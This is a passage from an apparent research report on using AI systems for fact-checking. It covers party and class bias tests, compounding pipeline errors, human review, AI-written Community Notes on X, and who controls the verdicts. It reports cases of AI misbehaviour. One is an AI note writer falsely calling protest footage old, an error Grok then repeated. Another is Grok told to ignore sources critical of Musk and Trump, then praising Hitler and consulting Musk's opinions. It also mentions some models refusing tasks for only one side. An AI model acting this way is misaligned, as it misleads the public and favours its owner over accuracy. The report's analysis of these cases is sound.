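The most detailed test of party labels is the Austrian experiment described earlier, in which LLMs judged statements about immigration. Its published version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), gives results for four GPT and Llama models. A label for the Greens made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely than it was with no label, and a label for the Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. A label for the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely. A label for the centre-right People's Party also made "negative" answers more likely, but by a smaller amount.

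In an earlier experiment, human coders read the same statements, and only the labels for the Greens and the FPÖ changed their answers. Labels for moderate parties also changed the models' answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders varied with the label too, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the FPÖ. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect.

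These effects are large, but they concern what a statement means, and the speaker's party can be useful evidence of that. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means something different when a Green politician says it than when an FPÖ politician does. The speaker's party has no bearing on whether a factual claim is true, such as the claim that unemployment fell by 200,000. The models also showed no consistent party effect on 200 statements about less divisive subjects. A fact-checking system is therefore most vulnerable to party bias when it extracts claims, because it has to decide what ambiguous sentences mean. It might read an FPÖ politician's vague remark about immigration as an accusation and a Green politician's identical remark as a neutral observation, then check two different claims. Extracting claims without showing the system the speaker's party would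 avoid this, although some sentences can't be understood without knowing who "we" are.

There is far less evidence on how party labels affect true-or-false verdicts. In October 2026, Lamasheva created a public repository of code that changes the party label on claims from LIAR, a dataset of PolitiFact ratings. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites the repository as concurrent work but doesn't report its results.

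AlDahoul and Zaki ran a party test of their own on 552 politically neutral claims, adding "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or no label to the poster's profile. They compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training made Llama 3.1 70B more doubtful of Republican posters relative to Democratic ones by roughly 0.8 percentage points. A second model built on the same base, Tülu 3 70B, moved the same way by about 2.5 points. A third, OLMo 2 32B, moved about one point in the other direction. (The paper reports these on a statistical scale, and the conversion holds for claims that the model finds about equally likely to be true or false.)

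These figures describe how much training changed each model's reaction to party, so they don't give the size of the gap in the finished model. Three model families were also less likely to judge a post false when it had a Democratic label than when it had no label. That could be favouritism towards Democrats, or a reaction to any poster who is open about their politics. AlDahoul and Zaki treat the party test as secondary. They also left out political claims, which probably made any effect smaller, since the Austrian models reacted to party mainly on a divisive subject.

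### Changing the poster's job

AlDahoul and Zaki's main experiment tested the effect of social class rather than party. They showed models a PolitiFact claim posted by an invented account and changed only the poster's occupation, for example from an accountant to a line cook. Models from six families judged up to 1,792 claims each.

Post-training made models more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs only when it followed Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. The effect was under one percentage point and appeared in Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 32B, but not in Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The best evidence that the recipe caused the effect is the comparison between Tülu 3 70B and Meta's version, because both were trained from the same base model.

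The researchers also examined the internal states of OLMo 2 32B. They averaged the difference between its states for lower-status and higher-status versions of the same poster, then added that difference to the model's states while it was answering. This pushed answers towards "true" in the base model, but towards "false" after the model was trained on example conversations. The model identified the posters' jobs equally well before and after this training, so the training changed how the jobs affected its answers. A search of the 866,138 example conversations found no obvious cause.

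Even this small effect nearly disappears in the final verdicts. The base model gave lower-status posters a net advantage of 0.9 percentage points, and the trained model treated the two groups about equally. Someone who audited only the trained model's verdicts would have found no problem, and that conclusion would have been correct for most practical purposes.

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran a similar test on seven commercial models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5) and three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). None showed more suspicion towards lower-status posters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. For the six models that gave ratings on this scale, the margins of error rule out more than 0.6 points of extra suspicion. This is convincing evidence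 that these models, when used without search, are not more suspicious of lower-status posters, but a model that shows no bias based on a poster's job could still be biased by the poster's political party.

The project also produced three false findings along the way, each from a mistake that an auditor of party bias could make.

1. **Rescaling the results.** Training makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, so its scores spread out. The researchers tried to correct for this by multiplying the original gap between jobs by the same factor before measuring the change. In one small model, the correction turned a change of almost nothing (0.011 on the paper's scale) into an apparent effect of 0.069. They now recommend reporting the plain change first.
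2. **Ignoring drift.** Training also altered how models reacted to details that can't matter, such as an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour. One such reaction moved by 0.029, more than the job effect of 0.021 in Tülu 3 70B. An auditor should include several irrelevant details and count a party effect only if it is larger than theirs.
3. **Testing a model that can't do the task.** Five of the 11 models the researchers tried failed basic checks. Some could barely tell true claims from false ones, and others ignored a poster's record of false posts. A model that never uses the profile will pass every test of bias against the person in it.

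The third problem also affected the commercial models. The one-word answers from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed when the poster had two earlier false posts. The researchers could rely on these models' ratings from 0 to 100, which did change. A paired test of party labels should likewise add information that ought to change the answer and check that it does.

### Ratings of real posts on X

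*@Grok Is This True?*, which examines the largest record of chatbot verdicts in public use, found that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

This alone doesn't show bias, because accurate checkers would produce the same pattern if Republicans on X posted more false claims, as studies using other judges suggest they did. The sample also wasn't random, because users chose which posts to ask about. Both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans. The ratings could exaggerate or understate the difference between the parties, depending on which posts users picked from each.

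Grok and Perplexity come from rival companies but show the same pattern, which is mildly reassuring. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity, so one company's deliberate tuning or desire to please its own users is unlikely to explain both results. But the bots could share a bias if they learned from much of the same text and found the same articles.

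To settle the question of political bias, researchers would need to know whether the bots rate true Republican posts inaccurate more often than true Democratic ones. The study compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on only 100 posts. Even if half came from each party, the margin of error on the difference between parties in how often the bots and fact-checkers agreed would be about 20 percentage points, and wider for true posts alone. A sample of several thousand true posts, judged by fact-checkers who couldn't see who wrote them, would be expensive but could detect gaps of a few points.

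### Countries and languages

Systems that check claims about wars have to treat countries evenly, as well as parties. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 invented conflict scenarios with help from researchers in international law. They ran each scenario twice, swapping which country was the aggressor and which was the target. For example, Russia attacked Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacked Russia in the other. Models had to classify the act in law, rate its severity and argue for each side.

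Claude Opus 4.5 compared the paired answers and scored their differences from 0 to 15, with higher scores for more unequal treatment. The researchers also included control pairs of fictional countries and of real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, to measure how much answers varied regardless of conflict. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control pairs, by between 0.5 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 2.1 points (Qwen3.5 122B). For some models, much of this gap came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as untrue, for only one of the two countries.

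An LLM judge could itself be biased, so Abboud and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge and with the countries' names hidden, and reached the same main conclusions. The test measures legal argument about imaginary events, which is a bigger limitation for fact-checking. A model that calls one country's attack an "invasion" and another's a "security operation" might still give the right date and death toll for both. But the control pairs would be useful in tests of party bias. If a model's verdicts change as much between two invented parties as between Democrats and Republicans, the auditor has found inconsistency rather than political bias.

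Language can also affect the size of a bias. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) put different politicians' names into the same sentences and asked models how positive each sentence was about the person. Models rated left-leaning politicians more positively and far-right ones more negatively. The pattern appeared in every language tested, but was stronger in English, French and Spanish. It was also stronger in larger models. As in the Austrian experiment, the models judged tone, not truth. An organisation that checks claims in several languages should run its paired tests in each of them, using local parties, because results for Democrats and Republicans in English may not apply to other languages and parties.

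### Common findings and untested models

When these tests find a consistent political lean, it is usually to the left. That holds for models' predicted votes, their ratings of American news outlets, the websites they cite and the tone they attribute to sentences about politicians. The effects are smaller and less consistent when a model judges whether a particular claim is true. In the German wording test, slant had no significant effect on three of the six models, and two of the other three leaned right on economic issues. In AlDahoul and Zaki's party test, the changes were at most a few percentage points and went in both directions. Neither a left-leaning questionnaire score nor a small effect in a laboratory test is enough for a buyer to judge whether a system's verdicts are fair.

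Part of the difference may arise because the tests mostly gave the models no evidence to find or weigh, while the strongest signs of political lean are in the choice of sources. A model could judge claims even-handedly when given no evidence and still reach slanted verdicts after reading a slanted selection of articles. None of these studies took a product that the public uses, changed the party of the speaker making a political claim, and then tracked how the product searched for evidence, weighed it and reached a verdict.

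The tests also leave gaps in which models they cover. The wording test used models from 2024 and 2025, and the outlet and citation studies used models at least as old. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the most recent commercial models in any of these experiments, but AlDahoul and Zaki tested them only on the poster's job and without search. Grok and Perplexity, the two that people on X asked for verdicts, appear only in the study of real posts, where nobody controlled which claims they were given.

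## Adding up the errors and deciding what people must review

Most of the figures so far describe one step of the pipeline, but a claim gets the right verdict only if every step works. A hypothetical system might extract 95% of the important claims correctly, flag 85% of those, find the right evidence for 80% of the flagged claims, and judge 90% of that last group correctly. It would get all four steps right for only 58% of the important claims (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.58).

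The table starts with 1,000 claims that deserve a check.

| Step | Claims lost | Claims left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extraction | 50 | 950 |
| Flagging | 142 | 808 |
| Finding evidence | 162 | 646 |
| Verdict | 65 | 581 |

The 227 claims lost in the last two steps can become wrong verdicts in public, while the 142 unflagged ones never get a verdict. The system is right on 581 of the 808 claims it flagged, or 72%. Counting the unflagged claims as errors lowers that figure, so a supplier and a critic can honestly quote different figures for the same product.

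Flagging 95% of claims instead of 85% would raise the total from 58% to 65%, about as much as using a model that never misjudged good evidence would raise it. But staff would also have more flags to read.

### Errors that fall on the same claims

Multiplying the rates gives the exact total when each rate describes the claims that survived the previous step, as in the example. Published rates usually come from separate tests on separate data. Multiplying these rates assumes that a claim that fails at one step is as likely as any other to fail at the next. Without that assumption, the same four rates could give any total from 50% to 80%. The total is 50% if no claim would fail at more than one step, and 80% if all the other failures fall on claims whose evidence the system would have missed anyway.

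Failures probably cluster, because a vague claim about a new subject is hard to extract, flag, research and judge. Suppose half the claims are easy, with success rates of 99%, 97%, 95% and 98% at the four steps, and half are hard, with rates of 91%, 73%, 65% and 82%. The average rate at each step is the same as before, but 62% of claims now survive all four. That includes 89% of the easy claims but only 35% of the hard ones. A party that campaigns on new subjects would make mostly hard claims, so its survival rate would be closer to 35%.

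The total can also be lower than 58%. If a supplier tested the evidence search on famous claims, or the verdict step on tidy passages chosen by people, that step's rate will drop when the steps run together.

A system sometimes judges a claim correctly without finding the right evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 judged 59.5% of claims correctly without any passages to read and 78% with passages from Wikipedia. If the illustrative system guessed right on 60% of the 162 claims for which it lacked the evidence, its total would rise to 68%, but readers who followed the links would find no good support for those extra verdicts.

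Measuring the whole chain directly is safer. An operator can run a few hundred labelled claims from recording to verdict and note the step where each one first goes wrong.

### Where people can step in

A person can intervene before anyone acts on a flag, before a verdict goes out, or after somebody complains. The table uses the earlier example of 660 flags a day, of which 170 deserve checking. The reading times for verdicts are rounded from Si and colleagues' experiment, and the other figures are invented.

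| When a person decides | Items a day | Time for each | Staff time a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before acting on a flag | 660 | 20 seconds | 3.7 hours |
| Before publishing, after reading the model's explanation | 170 | 1 minute | 2.8 hours |
| Before publishing, after reading the evidence | 170 | 2.5 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| After a complaint | 5 | 1 hour | 5 hours |

These times are too short for serious political claims, because people in the experiment read Wikipedia passages that software had already found for them. Full Fact's checkers look for the source of a statistic, offer a right of reply where appropriate and write an article, which colleagues review and edit. Checking 170 claims a day at three hours each would occupy about 64 people. A newsroom that wants to check claims this thoroughly has to publish far fewer verdicts.

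Waiting for complaints seems easy to the operator because most of the harm falls on other people. Readers have already seen the verdict by the time anyone complains, and some kinds of error draw far more complaints than others. A politician whom the system wrongly calls a liar will probably complain, but hardly anyone will report a falsehood that it missed. An operator who counts errors by counting complaints will therefore conclude that the system is too harsh, even if it mostly errs by letting falsehoods through.

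### Setting a threshold by harm

An operator can decide which verdicts need human review by assigning rough numbers to the possible harms. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false. Suppose that missing a false claim does 1 unit of harm, wrongly calling a true claim false does 5 units, and the staff time and delay of a human review count as 0.2 units.

- Publishing "false" automatically has an expected harm of 5 × (1 − *p*).
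- Publishing nothing has an expected harm of *p*.
- Asking a person costs 0.2.

With no reviewers, the earlier rule for declining to give a verdict applies, and the system should publish only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. With reviewers, it should publish automatically only when *p* is above 96%, drop the claim when *p* is below 20%, and send everything in between to a person.

This calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If their mistakes add another 0.2 units of expected harm to each review, the range of probabilities that justifies a review shrinks to between 40% and 92%. The calculation also requires actual probabilities, so RealTiCheck's thresholds, which are shares of supporting articles, would have to be converted first.

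The 5 is an editorial judgement. Someone who worries most about censorship might choose 20, and someone who worries most about a health scare might choose 1. Writing the number down at least lets outsiders argue with it, and makes it harder to apply different standards to the government and the opposition.

A needless flag costs far less than a missed claim, so the flagging threshold should be much lower.

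### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge claims written to be hard to verify. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read GPT-3.5's explanations were right 74% of the time, and those who read Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time but took two and a half times as long.

The explanations' apparent benefit depended on whether they were correct. Readers were right 87% of the time when the explanation was correct, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. People who judged those same claims without help were right 49% of the time. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they didn't notice a difference. Giving people arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they still did no better than people who just read the passages. Current models make fewer mistakes than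 GPT-3.5, but their mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that put the evidence in the same window as the AI verdict. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims and, for each one, chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

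Suppose reviewers like these handle 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. They would approve about 59 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones, raising the accuracy of published verdicts from 80% to 89%. But they would also send 34 verdicts for more research, 21 of which were already right.

Working reviewers might do worse than the participants in the experiment. Half of the AI verdicts participants saw were wrong, which gave them a reason to stay alert. A reviewer who has just approved 30 correct verdicts in a row has less reason to open the evidence for the next one.

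The written explanations had no significant effect on how often participants followed wrong advice, but participants opened all the evidence only 55 to 57% of the time when they had an explanation, compared with 83% when they didn't. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while providing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The two results may be compatible, because evidence already on the screen gives people something to check the explanation against. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

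A sensible review screen would therefore show the claim and the evidence first, and reveal the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has entered their own. This takes longer, and an operator who won't pay for the extra time should say that the review is light.

Professional fact-checkers may be harder to fool than crowdworkers, but they also want more than a verdict and a paragraph. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents. The fact-checkers needed to be able to retrace the path from claim to verdict, see the specific evidence behind it, and know what was uncertain or missing. A bare "87% confident" gives them none of this. The interviews don't prove that professionals would catch more errors if they had this information. An operator can test that by adding verdicts known to be wrong to the review queue and counting how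 many of them staff approve.

### AI-written Community Notes

On X, AI systems now write corrections in large numbers and human volunteers decide which ones the public sees. Raters mark each proposed note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm then fits a model that works roughly like this:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

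It infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters don't, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both groups like a note, its score rises, and X displays the note under the post once the score passes a threshold. In practice this takes at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026).

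AI writers must pass automated checks before raters see their notes. Of a writer's last 50 notes, at least 95% must have links that load and at least 98% must be free of abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will find that the notes address the post without giving opinions. None of these checks tests whether the linked page supports the note. Once an AI writer passes, its daily limit depends on its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of the notes that count. One unhelpful note cancels one helpful note, so the penalty is much milder than the five to one in the calculation above.

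The AI share of helpful notes rose from 11% to about 18% in the winter of 2025–26 and kept growing. Indicator found that in the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes on display. The most recent figures are for September 2026, when six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes by AI writers (DiResta, 2026, in *Briefing*). People had been proposing fewer notes since Grok arrived on X, but between September 2025 and March 2026 they proposed a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 a month.

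That last count comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. In those seven months, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that received a final rating, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. Ratings took about six hours for both. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes, which matters because volunteers' time is the scarce resource.

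Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and got the opposite result on display rates. X displayed 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of the human notes on the same posts. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51). X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Display rates are evidently a poor way to compare writers unless their notes had similar exposure.

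Li and Bakker also broke the ratings down by viewpoint. On a 100-point scale, AI notes scored about 10 points higher than human notes with neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher with right-leaning raters. All of these figures measure approval, and people across the political spectrum can rate a note helpful even when it is wrong. However, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study, published before X allowed AI note writers, in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate.

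### The false note about the MSNBC video

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Boston. A proposed note on X wrongly said the video was from 2017. PolitiFact confirmed through a television monitoring service that the footage had aired that day, and four local stations had shown similar views.

An AI system wrote the note. X labelled it "proposed by an experimental AI contributor", as Copeland, Ma and Malhotra reported for BBC Verify, and CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified the account as a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The note's three links were about protests in Boston in 2017, and none showed that the footage was old.

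X never displayed the note to the public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread widely. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that later disappeared. Grok repeated it too, apparently because it had drawn on the proposed note. Anyone who saw the screenshot and then asked Grok to check the claim got the same mistake twice, which shows why errors at different steps aren't independent. Both bots eventually corrected themselves.

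The note's failure to win approval does not show that human review worked. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes have not yet received enough ratings, so most notes fail to appear whether they are right or wrong. The review also came too late to contain the error, because the draft was already visible to thousands of people and to a chatbot. An operator should keep unreviewed verdicts out of public view and out of its own systems' search results.

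X's largest AI writer now has a check for this kind of error. When it drafts a claim that a video is old, a model compares screenshots of the post and the linked pages, and rejects the draft unless a source contains exactly the same footage. Other AI writers don't have to use this check.

Requiring agreement also leaves false claims uncorrected. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that counting was rigged in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, and both people and bots proposed notes, but no note won enough agreement to appear. DiResta, who approves each of the bot's notes by hand, also found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official has already said.

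### What to log and publish

Outsiders could do much of this research because X publishes its notes and ratings. An operator that makes verdicts, or sells software for making them, should keep at least the following records and regularly publish the totals.

- Misses as well as false flags. Miller and colleagues estimated theirs from the notes that people wrote: in X's largest feed, their filter discarded 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which a human-written note later appeared.
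- False positive rates and recall for each party or viewpoint, with the number of claims behind each figure and the politics of the people who labelled them.
- What reviewers did, including how often they overruled the system, how long they took, and how many planted errors they approved.
- Every complaint and correction, with the time from publication to repair and a list of the copies that also needed fixing. Deleted verdicts should stay in the log. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a public tracker, has to leave out about 5% of helpful notes because they are missing from X's files.
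- Each change to the model, instructions, thresholds or sources, with its date and the test results before and after. Miller and colleagues froze their system for four weeks so that their measurements described a single version, and a supplier's accuracy figure should name the version it belongs to.

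## Who controls the judgement

Few readers will study a system's error rates before believing its verdicts; they mostly go by who issues them. Philosophers use the term "epistemic authority" for the standing to have others accept one's judgement as a reason to believe something. Fact-checking newsrooms used to earn that standing separately. With automation, many newsrooms can depend on the same tool or model, and its owner can change it quickly.

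### When it makes sense to defer

Linda Zagzebski gives a strong defence of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that a person should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting the authority's beliefs is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out alone. The authority's belief then replaces the person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose a reader judges claims about crime figures correctly 70% of the time and a checker 90% of the time. If the reader uses their own judgement instead of the checker's on one claim in five, with no special insight into which ones to choose, their accuracy is 86%, compared with 90% if they always defer.

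Jennifer Lackey and others object that someone who has set aside their own reasons has no way to notice when the authority is badly wrong. The objection matters for chatbots because their mistakes can be strange. A New Yorker who watched Zohran Mamdani become mayor shouldn't stop believing it happened because Grok's answer contradicts it. It seems better to give a reliable source a lot of weight but keep enough of one's own evidence to catch absurd errors. Zagzebski's test also has to be applied subject by subject, since a model could pass it for official statistics but not for photographs taken that morning.

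In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that when experts disagree, laypeople look at five things about each one: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how they are rated by qualified judges, their interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

Grok's answers often give readers little information for the first of these. *Fact-check?* used an LLM to classify Grok's answers to verification requests from early 2026. Only 30.4% named or linked to a source, while 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. Goldman thinks the track record may be a layperson's best guide, but an AI system's record applies only to the version that produced it. A chatbot's model, instructions and search tool may all have changed since last year, whereas a human checker who was careful then is probably still careful now.

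The agreement of other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time on true and false claims alike, and a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the checker calls it false, the odds that it is false become 4 to 1. If a second, independent and equally accurate checker agrees, they rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the second checker just repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so an outsider learns nothing from the number of followers who agree.

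*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople can't settle technical disputes themselves, but argues that trying to work out which expert is more reliable won't dependably give them better justified beliefs either. If that is even partly right, readers can't be the main safeguard, and it matters a great deal who runs the systems and who can overrule them.

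### Suppliers and funders

Full Fact's tools have served more than 40 organisations, so a change to its scoring models can alter what fact-checkers in many countries see first. The charity leaves verdicts to its users, which limits its influence over them. Its dependence on a few funders was the more immediate problem.

In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, worth more than £1 million the year before. That was over a third of the charity's £2.9 million income in 2024 (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*). Tobitt lists about £849,000 in Google grants, and the rest presumably came through other funds that Google supports. Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and now probably publishes fewer fact-checks than a year earlier.

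The software's users were paying little for it. Full Fact's *Funding* lists £522,632 from a Google-backed fund for Full Fact AI in 2023, and £10,822 from sales of the tools. In 2024 the fund gave £443,482, and the largest listed sale, to the Arab journalism organisation ARIJ, was £93,474. Google was in effect paying for other organisations' fact-checking software. When Google stopped, checkers in the Arab world lost access, although they had no part in the decision.

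Full Fact believes that Google and other American companies wanted to please the Trump administration, but companies also end grants for more ordinary reasons. The charity says that its funders have no say in its editorial decisions, and nothing in the record suggests that Google tried to influence a verdict. However, a funder can still reduce the number of verdicts by withdrawing its money.

Google also controlled whether searchers noticed fact-checks. In mid-2025 it stopped using ClaimReview markup to highlight fact-checks in search results. Poynter (2025) reports that checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles over ten years, and that Google estimated in 2019 that people saw the fact-check results about 4 billion times a year. Google called the change a "minor cleanup" that affected few results and had no impact on rankings or traffic to the articles. But traffic doesn't measure all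 of the value, because ClaimReview let people see the conclusion without clicking. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports that, in a survey of the charity's own recent work, 10 to 15% of searches displayed text suggesting the opposite of its conclusion. The survey was small, and Full Fact had just lost its Google funding, but anyone can repeat the test.

Meta's decision affected more people. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme, which paid outside organisations to check posts and attached their findings. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, Mark Zuckerberg said that the checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Poynter instead describes the move as apparent deference to an administration hostile to fact-checking, and both accounts could be true. Meta kept the programme in other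 countries and paid the charity Full Fact £342,712 for it in 2025. Tobitt quotes Full Fact's head of public affairs calling access to Meta's users an "absolute godsend", because the labels reach people who would never visit a fact-checking site. Checkers who lose that access can still publish, but they mostly reach people who already look for fact-checks.

### Owners of chatbots and platforms

Whoever runs a chatbot can change its judgements directly. The best-documented examples involve Grok, and are known from xAI's public statements and published instructions.

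In February 2025, users got xAI's chatbot Grok to display its instructions and found one to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing the instructions.

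The next change was official and came in early July, after Musk had complained about the sources Grok trusted. xAI added one line to Grok's published instructions telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and another telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said that a separate update had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours. When Grok 4 came out later that week, users noticed it searching for Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions, and xAI rewrote the instructions again.

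These episodes matter for fact-checking because a one-line instruction about which sources to distrust can change thousands of verdicts, and readers can't tell which version of the instructions produced a verdict. They also show that results can be slanted without the owner planning it. By xAI's account, either one employee made both changes or two employees made one each.

X also decides which corrections its users may see. Under its rules, a Community Note can appear publicly only if it calls a post potentially misleading. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify, and found 2,981 notes saying that such posts were not misleading. X could not display any of these notes, although it says it plans to allow this. Grok can tell users that a post is true, and did so for 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Of X's two systems, only Grok, whose instructions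 the company writes, can publicly confirm a true post that users doubt. There were about thirty Grok answers for every queried post with a visible note. At busy times, X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers.

A small number of accounts write a growing share of the notes. Some of this concentration began before AI. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that 1% of authors had written 36% of the helpful notes since the start of 2024. In May 2026, Indicator described the people behind the busiest AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. X's own accounts now dominate, so the company drafts most of the notes that volunteers approve. This is odd for a programme meant to take such judgements away from the company. The programme's owner has also accused it of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", according to Indicator's *Community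 fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

Grok may also have drawn volunteers away. Zhou and Hou used activity in the three months before the bot's launch to project what would have happened without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below the projection, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*. The timing fits, but the three-month baseline is short and probably included Trump's return to office, so activity may have fallen because political news calmed down afterwards. Renault, Mosleh and Rand saw the same fall and suspected that people were using chatbots instead of notes, but said they couldn't establish the cause from their data.

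Bobek and colleagues found limited overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that attract notes, which suggests that the two systems serve different purposes. This weakens the case that Grok substitutes for notes but does not refute it. Volunteers have limited time, and someone who gets an answer from Grok in seconds may lose interest in writing notes at all.

### Governments

A government has more power than a company because it can attach legal penalties to a verdict. In April 2023, India amended its internet rules to let a unit of the central government identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the government's own business. Platforms that kept such posts online risked losing their protection from liability for what users wrote. They would have had little reason to take that risk for a user's post, so the unit could have suppressed material without ordering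 its removal.

The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges split over it in January 2024. The government named its press office's fact-checkers as the unit in March, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. The High Court struck down the rule in September after a third judge found it unconstitutional, partly because its key terms were vague and it restricted speech beyond what the constitution allows.

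The government's checkers may have been right about most of the posts they examined, but they would have been judging criticism of their own employer, with penalties for anyone who sided with the critic. Automation would make a unit like this far more powerful, because claim matching could find every copy of a post that the government had called false, and a platform could remove them all before a court had reviewed any of them.

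American pressure has been less direct. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or similar fields, and to refuse those they judged responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. Officials presented the policy as a defence of free expression, but it also gives fact-checkers abroad who hope to work in America a reason to choose another career. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only LLMs that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Few people object to those criteria, but the government decides which models meet them, and model makers want its contracts.

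### When everyone uses the same model

Even with a well-meaning owner, a shared system can make the public worse informed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. They prove that, under two conditions on the rankings' errors, there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm does best to use regardless of what the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the same list, without the fresh assessment of the candidates that a separate ranking would provide.

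A similar problem arises when newsrooms choose which claims to check. Suppose two newsrooms monitor the same sources with separate tools, and each tool misses 20% of the important claims. If the misses are independent, both newsrooms miss the same claim only 4% of the time. If both then switch to the same better tool, which misses 15%, each newsroom misses fewer claims than before, but the share missed by both rises to 15%. The two old tools together would miss fewer claims than the new one unless the correlation between their misses was above roughly 0.69.

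How much harm this does depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. But some individuals can lose a lot even when total welfare falls little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected LLM, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one model wrongly calls a politician a liar, other models may do the same.

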